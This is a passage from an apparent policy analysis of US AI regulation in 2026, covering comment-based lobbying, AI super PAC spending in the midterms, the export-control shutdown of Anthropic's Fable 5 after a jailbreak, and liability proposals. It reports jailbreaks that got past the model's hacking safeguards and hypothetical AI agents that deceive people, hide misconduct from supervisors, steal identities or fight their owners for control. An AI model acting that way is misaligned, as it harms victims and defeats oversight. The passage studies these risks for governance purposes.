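Written comments give a less lopsided picture. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a binding rule, and companies could use this stage to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information, using language models to identify the evidence each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities,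 government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The researchers found little evidence that comments alone let companies control what regulators know.

Tran and colleagues measured what people sent to the agencies, so they can't say whose comments changed a rule. They review studies of American rulemaking in general, which have found that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. If that also holds for AI, the companies' advantage must come from something other than better-sourced comments, perhaps from private meetings that leave no public record.

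Tran and colleagues set aside more than 10,000 comments that were too short to contain much of substance. About 80 per cent of these came from individuals. Public-choice economists would expect roughly this pattern. Thousands of people cared enough to write a paragraph, but few had a reason to spend a week on a detailed submission, whereas a company's lawyers can.

Much of the AI industry wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. A company can sincerely prefer one set of rules to fifty. A strong federal law might also make people safer than weak state laws would, but preemption amounts to deregulation if the federal law requires little.

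In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. President Trump later issued an executive order against such laws. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. A White House policy framework from March 2026 also focused on preempting state laws, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The AI companies lost the open vote in the Senate but did much better with the president. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, and California's SB 53 had already become law despite the industry's preference for federal rules.

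### Money in the 2026 midterms

Donations came up as important in only four of the 17 interviews in early 2024, when the AI industry had barely started making them. In the elections of November 2026, the industry tried to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Fairshake had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, and it claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, lost his seat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as collecting a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. If politicians are frightened enough, much of the money can go unspent.

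Leading the Future, the largest political network focused on AI, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm, gave $25 million each. The network wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too friendly to the industry.

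| Campaign group | Main supporters | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Won safe seats; lost the close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

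Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent $44.4 million on candidates, compared with $27.9 million for the industry side, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) gives a higher total of $79 million, from a different tracker. Either total is about 2 per cent of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

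The side asking for rules had more money, which seems to contradict the public-choice prediction, but part of that money also came from the industry. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First. Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its gifts on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

Under R Street's theory, Anthropic would be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. It warns of catastrophe, and it might also benefit if its rivals had to pay for precautions that it already takes. Its donations can't show which motive matters more. A sceptic who suspects self-interest should be able to point to a provision that would burden Anthropic's competitors without making anyone safer. The industry is also hard to describe as a single interest group when the leaders of two frontier developers are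 funding opposite sides.

The most expensive contest was a June primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

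Sledge thinks the publicity from that race helped drive the industry out of close contests. Using federal records up to late October, he found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it.

We can learn very little from such victories, as the crypto industry's record shows. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake's claim that it backed winners in about 92 per cent of its races. By her count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

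Among the close races in November, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, with $4.8 million in support of the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network's candidates also lost the other two races that Gage classes as competitive. But in one Florida district, the Democrat it backed beat the Republican backed by Public First.

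The pro-safety groups' results are not much better evidence of influence. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans was likely to do well whatever it said about AI. Public First supported candidates from both parties, and its results mostly followed the national swing. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten people between them, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90 per cent chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39 per cent of the time. The real chance would be higher, since a national swing pushes many races in the same direction.

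The defeats may still change how Congress treats the companies. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money. He predicts that early in 2027 they will pass a law that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models and is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in 2026. The law would need President Trump's signature, which Hashim thinks is now more likely but far from certain.

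Model approval is the kind of licensing that Ball and Tabarrok oppose. If Congress passes it, the cause will be the industry's weakness and public pressure on politicians, so capture would be a poor explanation for the law. Capture could still happen afterwards, because an agency would apply the law for years with few voters watching, and the companies would have every reason to keep sending people to its meetings.

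### How far AI moved votes

Poll results seem to differ widely on how much voters cared about AI. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, less than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, against 22 per cent for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 3 per cent called AI the most important problem facing the country. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports both polls. But in an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor.

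The wording of the questions explains much of the gap. The first two polls asked for one issue, so a voter who cared most about prices and somewhat less about AI counted only under prices. The exit poll let people rate AI without choosing it over other issues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that even more voters cited the cost of living, government corruption and the war with Iran. They work for the Center for AI Safety, which would welcome proof that AI had decided the election, but they say the issue's effect on the races for Congress is unclear.

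Politicians evidently thought that talking about AI could win votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee raised AI and data centres in its messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

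Most of the campaigning was about more ordinary complaints, such as electricity bills, jobs and tax breaks for data centres. This supports Tabarrok's claim that politicians will use fear of AI for other purposes. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Such bans could slow AI development a little or move it to other states and countries, but they would not make developers test models for dangerous abilities.

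The data-centre votes contradict public-choice theory less than they seem to. People who live beside a proposed data centre may face noise and higher bills, so they too are a small group with a lot at stake. They could also vote on the question directly, without having to persuade an official. The danger of an AI catastrophe is spread across everybody, and nobody has yet held a local ballot on it.

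### People who fear AI and distrust regulators

More Americans dislike AI than like it. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that 26 per cent of voters feel positive about AI and 46 per cent feel negative. Only 10 per cent of Americans say they are more excited than concerned about it. These questions cover every kind of worry, so they don't measure how many people expect a catastrophe.

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Roughly six in ten of the adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Roughly six in ten also worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. More than half of the experts gave each of these answers too.

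The two groups add up to about 120 per cent of American adults, so at least a fifth of adults distrusted the government's ability to regulate AI and still worried mainly that it would do too little. The true share could be as high as three-fifths. Either way, people who expect regulators to do badly but want them to do more are common, and they probably outnumber the regulation sceptics, who share that distrust but want regulators to do less.

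A sceptic can reply that people can ask for more regulation in a survey without giving anything up. Pew did not mention higher prices, delayed medicines or who would run the agency in its question, and did not offer liability or private auditing as alternatives. Someone who answered "not far enough" in 2024 may have been thinking of fake videos or their own job, and might oppose a licensing law once they saw what it did.

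## The 2026 US restrictions on frontier models as a test

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. It had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Regulation sceptics had long predicted how officials would use such a power, and many safety advocates had been asking for something like it. The case is therefore a small test of both sides' expectations, although the officials involved have published very little about it.

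### From voluntary review to export controls

In April Anthropic limited access to a model called Mythos to a small group of companies and institutions because it thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about attacks on the financial system and helped push through an executive order on cybersecurity. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. After weeks of conflict inside the White House, President Trump signed a much weaker version on 2 June.

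Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. Developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they shared it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The rest of the order mostly concerned cyber-defence.

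The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to that section, so officials could still use powers that Congress had given them in other laws.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public a week later, well before the framework was due. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards that sent questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, was available only to vetted organisations. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about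 another subject, and the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent.

The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, could use either model. The company had no way to check its customers' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

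Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The administration agreed to a broad release of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

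### The legal basis

Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. They let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

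The regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone use a model counts as releasing it. A customer gets answers from the model but never sees its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

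The department could reply that foreign companies can put millions of questions to a model and use the answers to train their own, a process called distillation, which Anthropic has often complained about. But engineers can also, with great effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The letter was also odd in citing a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, while applying to foreigners of every nationality.

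In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to defend the legal theory. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which may include cyberweapons, so an answer that helped someone build one might itself be an export. On this theory, a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop such answers. But Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

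Anthropic complied with the controls within five hours, although Just Security, a website on law and national security, had argued that courts would immediately block any attempt at a permit system without a plausible basis in statute. One customer-facing company, Legion Legaltech, filed a lawsuit on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A developer that needs an agency's goodwill to get its main product back has little reason to spend months suing it, so officials may be able to secure compliance even when their legal authority is weak.

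### How real the danger was

The administration gave two reasons for acting. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In his letter, Lutnick instead warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

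A jailbreak explains only part of what Lutnick did. American criminals could have used it as easily as foreigners, but his order applied only to foreigners. The order also covered Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards even without a jailbreak. Concern about foreign intelligence better explains the inclusion of Mythos 5. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access to Mythos, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when officials asked. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Jassy's call may have influenced the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

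Anthropic disputed the danger on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to Anthropic, the demonstration found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes the jailbreak sound somewhat more serious, reporting that in one case the researchers got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

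Like Amazon's researchers, a team at Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards. Xander Davies of the institute said his team had built a jailbreak "within a few hours of access" that drew harmful answers to single questions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The team had also made substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock most of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic replied that nobody had completed one, which was consistent with what Davies had said.

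By 12 June, the company had itself called this kind of model too dangerous for general release, and at least two competent teams had broken through part of the model's protection. If officials had waited for a full evaluation, attackers might have had several more weeks of access. A suspension was also easy to reverse. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, acknowledged in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern, but thought it might equally be disproportionate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticised the administration, also accepted that the action might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

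The benefit depends on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. Suppose, using invented figures, that the jailbreak raised the chance of a major cyberattack by one percentage point a month. Eighteen days without the models would have avoided about 0.6 points of risk, while a lasting repair would have avoided nearly 12 over the following year. Most of the benefit would have come from the repair, and if Anthropic had agreed to make it, it could have done so while still selling the model. If GPT-5.5 offered attackers the same help, as Anthropic maintained, neither measure would have reduced the risk much.

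Anthropic did repair the safeguards by training a new classifier, a program that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that it blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the shutdown had little to fix. However, safeguards that are strong in general can still have one serious flaw, and the company's one-line summary of the government's tests is weaker evidence than the results themselves.

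The shutdown may also have hurt defenders. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and concluded that Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders" would ask. In her view, the government had harmed its own interests. But Anthropic's other models remained available, so organisations that already used the earlier Mythos model presumably kept it and lost only the newer model's improvements.

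### Who made the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but several other people influenced the decision. Bessent passed on Jassy's warning and had been leading the administration's response to Mythos. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent had clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who was holding his own technical meetings.

Technical agencies helped to end the ban. Commerce Department teams led the discussions with Anthropic, and the NSA, Cairncross and the White House science office took part, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). It is much less clear whether any of these agencies tested the jailbreak before Lutnick acted on it by sending the letter, about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, points out that the American and British governments had both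 examined Fable 5 before its release. Nobody has explained how that review affected the decision, if it did.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about this on 18 June in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked who had done the technical evaluations, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and whether the department had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide that it had done enough.

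### Licensing with unknown requirements

By 26 June, Ball, who prefers private oversight, thought events had confirmed his view that the supposedly voluntary order created a licensing system. In a Foundation for American Innovation post that day, he cited the removal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6, and complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence. He thought even the administration did not know which safety practices would satisfy it.

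GPT-5.6 is his better example. Lutnick had to send a formal order to stop Fable 5, but OpenAI held back its model after a request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and took the request as a threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the delay as "Bad news". A company might also cooperate because it shares the government's worry or wants its business, so the motive remains uncertain. Either way, OpenAI asked the government before releasing a model to the public and waited for its answer, which is most of what a licensing system requires.

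R Street objects that all software has flaws that need repair. Anthropic and many security experts agree that nobody yet knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. If one jailbreak is enough to take a model off the market, then every company breaks the rule and officials can choose which ones to punish. Adam Thierer fears that they will choose the companies they dislike.

Anthropic was an obvious candidate because it was still fighting the Pentagon in court over the supply chain designation, and in October 2025 Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated Lutnick's order, writing that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

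Other facts fit this explanation less well. Bessent had helped reopen communication with Anthropic that spring, and Sacks said the administration valued the company's technical work. The first warning came from an investor that had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and had much to lose if it suffered. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the president, also had to delay its model, though it did not have to withdraw a product already in use.

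### The secret framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House then declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials previewed it that month for selected technology companies. The previews generally left out smaller companies and developers of open models, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

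Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, sued for the records. The government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not even know which models it covered.

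Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, it might give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to pass. But it could keep the tests secret and still publish the deadlines, the names of the responsible officials and a way to appeal. The secrecy gives large, established companies that attended the preview an advantage over small ones that have not seen the framework and can't plan releases around it. Public-choice economists would predict something close to this, and the officials created the advantage without a licensing statute.

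The Center for American Progress also worries about abuse, because the framework lets officials help choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a model. It imagines an administration secretly giving its own party access before an election and refusing the other party. It has no evidence that this has happened, but without public records it would be hard to find out.

### Whether a statute would have prevented it

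Many safety advocates disliked the June order almost as much as the sceptics did, but they blamed the lack of a proper law. In Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had welcomed the voluntary reviews and asked Congress to make them mandatory. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, said that the shutdown had not improved safety and objected that the administration had bypassed its own new framework and used the "least answerable instrument" available.

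Anthropic took a similar position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders two days before Lutnick's letter, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. While complying with the order, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. A frontier developer has commercial reasons to want predictable rules, but it is hard to see how endorsing this power during a shutdown helped Anthropic against its rivals.

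*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, July 2026) identified two gaps that such a law might fill. The United States had no standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks and no moderate remedies for the problems it found. With more remedies, an agency could have ordered Anthropic to block the jailbreak within a week, or limited only the functions that worried it. The executive order already provides for part of this. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the NSA's benchmark is the kind of measurement a mandatory system would need.

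Ball and Thierer can reply that Lutnick did act under a statute, an export-control law that Congress passed in 2018 for other purposes. A new AI law would not repeal it, so officials who preferred the faster and more secretive method could go on using it. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to limit the old powers as well as create new ones. The Center for American Progress proposes something like this, with temporary restrictions, compulsory disclosure and access to the courts, whatever legal authority an administration uses. The approval law that Hashim expects Congress to pass in 2027 would not solve this problem if it only added another power.

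The restrictions also pose a problem for the sceptics, because defeating a licensing bill does not keep AI free of government control if officials can improvise a substitute in an afternoon. Winter and Bullock had warned about this kind of hurried rule-making. Cowen had hoped that informal contact between the companies and security officials would prevent a sudden attempt to take control. In June officials made such an attempt despite that contact, though it lasted only 18 days and fell far short of taking over the company.

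### How well the case fits public-choice theory

The episode fits the theory best on discretion and secrecy. Officials used a broad power without published criteria, kept their reasons confidential and showed the later framework mainly to big companies. Bessent and Lutnick also had an incentive familiar from the history of the FDA. If they had ignored Jassy's warning and hackers had then used Fable 5 against a bank, they would have been blamed. They were much less likely to lose their jobs for cutting customers off from the model for 18 days.

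Favouritism is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Suppose hostility to Anthropic and concern for security were equally likely to have driven the decision. The chance that officials would put formal controls on Anthropic alone might be 90 per cent if they were hostile and still 60 per cent if they were concerned about security, because Anthropic had released the model that first caused the alarm. Controls on Anthropic alone should then raise the probability of hostility from 50 to 60 per cent, and the limits on GPT-5.6 would lower it again. Both motives could also have played a part, if the earlier quarrel made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's assurances.

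Several predictions failed. Tabarrok expected politicians to ignore AI risk, but these officials acted within a day. However, they were responding to an immediate cyber threat, and his argument was mainly about extinction. Industry capture doesn't explain the decision either, since no company is known to have asked for the ban and it hurt the leading developers. The most awkward fact is that the administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how it ended up intervening company by company, without clear rules. A public-choice economist could say that officials' incentives outweighed their ideology. That may be true, but the theory could have explained inaction just as easily, so the decision is only weak evidence for it.

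The case also tests a different kind of regulation from the one most safety advocates want. An export order drafted in a day can't show how an agency with a budget and published standards, whose decisions could be appealed, would behave. The order is still evidence against assuming that officials would use a broad power carefully. The case also drew public attention because it was dramatic. If officials quietly persuaded other companies to fix dangerous models that spring, nobody would have written about it, and the record of informal oversight would be better than this episode suggests.

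The biggest gap is in the evidence on security. To know whether the shutdown reduced the danger, researchers would need the government's tests of the jailbreak, a comparison with other models available at the time, and figures on attacks before and during the 18 days. They would also need to know whether any foreign intelligence service had gained access to Mythos 5. The administration has published none of this. In the notation used earlier, C was above zero, because customers around the world lost a product they relied on. The difference between p and q, on which Tabarrok's argument depends, could have been positive, negative or zero.

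## Liability in place of rules

Some sceptics of AI regulation would rely instead on tort law, which covers most lawsuits over harm other than broken contracts. If a farmer's fertiliser poisons a river, tort law lets the people downstream make him pay, which gives him a reason to use less of it. Similarly, an AI developer that expects to pay for the harm its models do has a reason to test them for longer or release them later, and no agency has to judge in advance which models are safe.

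But nobody can sue after a disaster that kills everyone. To address this, Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, have each proposed charging developers heavily for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

### What ordinary lawsuits can reach

In most American accident cases, the victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, which means failing to take reasonable care, and that this caused the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects most AI developers to escape liability under this standard. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model would probably not be negligent, even if its engineers knew that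 people would get past the safeguards. Those tests may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe.

Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to apply it to training and deploying frontier models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, consider this possible but point out that courts rarely add to the list. They consider negligence more promising. In one of their examples, a company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines all over the world. They think existing law could plausibly make the company pay.

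*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill, which Weil helped design, to cover harms that negligence law would miss. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly decides to steal people's identities. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer neglected. The bill would make the developer liable if a person who behaved as the agent did would have committed a tort, and if nobody who used or modified the model intended or could have foreseen the behaviour.

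Neither standard solves the judgment-proof problem, which is that a firm cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion is choosing between two designs with the same chance of disaster. A disaster would do $50 billion of harm with the first design and $5 trillion with the second. The shareholders lose $50 billion either way, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to prefer the less destructive design. Insurance raises the limit, but in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At the value American agencies put on a life, that covers about 1,000 deaths.

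### Hanson's formula

Hanson worries less than most safety advocates about sudden disaster, but he wanted a policy that would impose little burden if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, he considers a "foom", in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it and it kills everyone. For that to happen, the system has to find an enormous and secret improvement, change its values, and either hide its plans from its owners or defeat them. Because so many things have to go wrong, Hanson infers that there should be many near misses, such as a system that tries and fails to deceive its owners, for every full disaster.

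He would make owners strictly liable, require them to carry insurance and set the damages at

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose M (more than zero) and F (more than one). N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven describe the system: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, handled a wide range of tasks, deceived people on purpose, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole other people's property. The eighth is that the owners monitored it negligently.

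Suppose M is $10 million, F is 3 and an accident does $10 million of damage. If none of the conditions applies, the owner owes $20 million. If three apply, it owes $540 million, and if all eight apply, about $131 billion. Because of M, a near miss that met all eight conditions but did only trivial damage would still cost the owner about $66 billion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic safety advocates, wrote that he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. In a LessWrong reply also called *Foom Liability*, the writer at first took the idea for a near-total ban on human-level AI, then decided it would be a modest improvement on any likely pause.

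Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, as one would expect of a public-choice economist. Weil told AXRP that it would not limit them much, because a system can be partly self-improving or somewhat deceptive, and a jury would still have to decide what counts. He also saw no good reason to give the eight conditions equal weight. The conditions have also dated a little, because most AI agents now handle a wide range of tasks. With F at 3, almost any accident these agents caused would carry nine times the basic damages, even if it had nothing to do with a foom.

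### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would have juries estimate the risk directly. He would use punitive damages to make a developer pay for a catastrophe it risked but did not cause. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malicious or reckless behaviour.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but nobody could collect $10 trillion from the developer afterwards. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance of a smaller accident, which reveals the same fault and which the developer can afford to pay for. If the court adds $5 billion to the compensation for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay 0.2 × $5 billion, or $1 billion, and so bears the whole catastrophic risk. In general, if p is the chance of the catastrophe, L the loss and s the chance of the smaller accident,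 the extra damages should be

p × L / s.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) gives a more concrete example. An AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each participant another $20 million. This simplified example charges the full $2 billion to a single lawsuit, which is correct only if the lawsuit was certain to happen. If the lawsuit had only a 20 per cent chance of happening, the extra damages should be $10 billion.

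The scheme therefore depends on how common the smaller accidents are. The table is based on the same 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm and on the assumption that the developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion in punitive damages.

| Chance of a smaller accident | Smaller accidents per catastrophe | Extra damages needed | Share of the catastrophic risk the developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
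| 20% | 2,000 | $5 billion | All of it |
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion | All of it |
| 2% | 200 | $50 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | 10 | $1 trillion | 1% |

Extinction is much harder to cover. If eight billion lives are worth just $1 million each, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and a developer that can pay $10 billion bears the full risk only if there are 800,000 near misses for every extinction. Weil assumed in the original paper that companies might be able to insure against as much as $1 trillion of harm, which would lower the number to 8,000. Partial coverage still gives developers a reason to take cheap precautions. A developer that bears 1 per cent of a $1 billion risk would spend up to $10 million to remove it.

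American law would also have to change. Courts normally allow punitive damages only with proof of malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, it would be $90 million, less than 5 per cent of the risk he wants the developer to bear. He notes that some precedents allow higher multiples, and a statute could remove the malice requirement, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit.

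A jury would also have to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If it chose 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 in the first example, the extra damages would be $50 billion. Weil replies that rough guesses are good enough as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. He adds that a regulator has to make the same guess before anyone has seen how the system fails. This is a good answer to sceptics who think officials know too little, but it doesn't apply equally to every rule. An agency can require a company to secure its model files without deciding which estimate is right, because the security is worth its cost in both cases.

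### Fewer small accidents, same large risk

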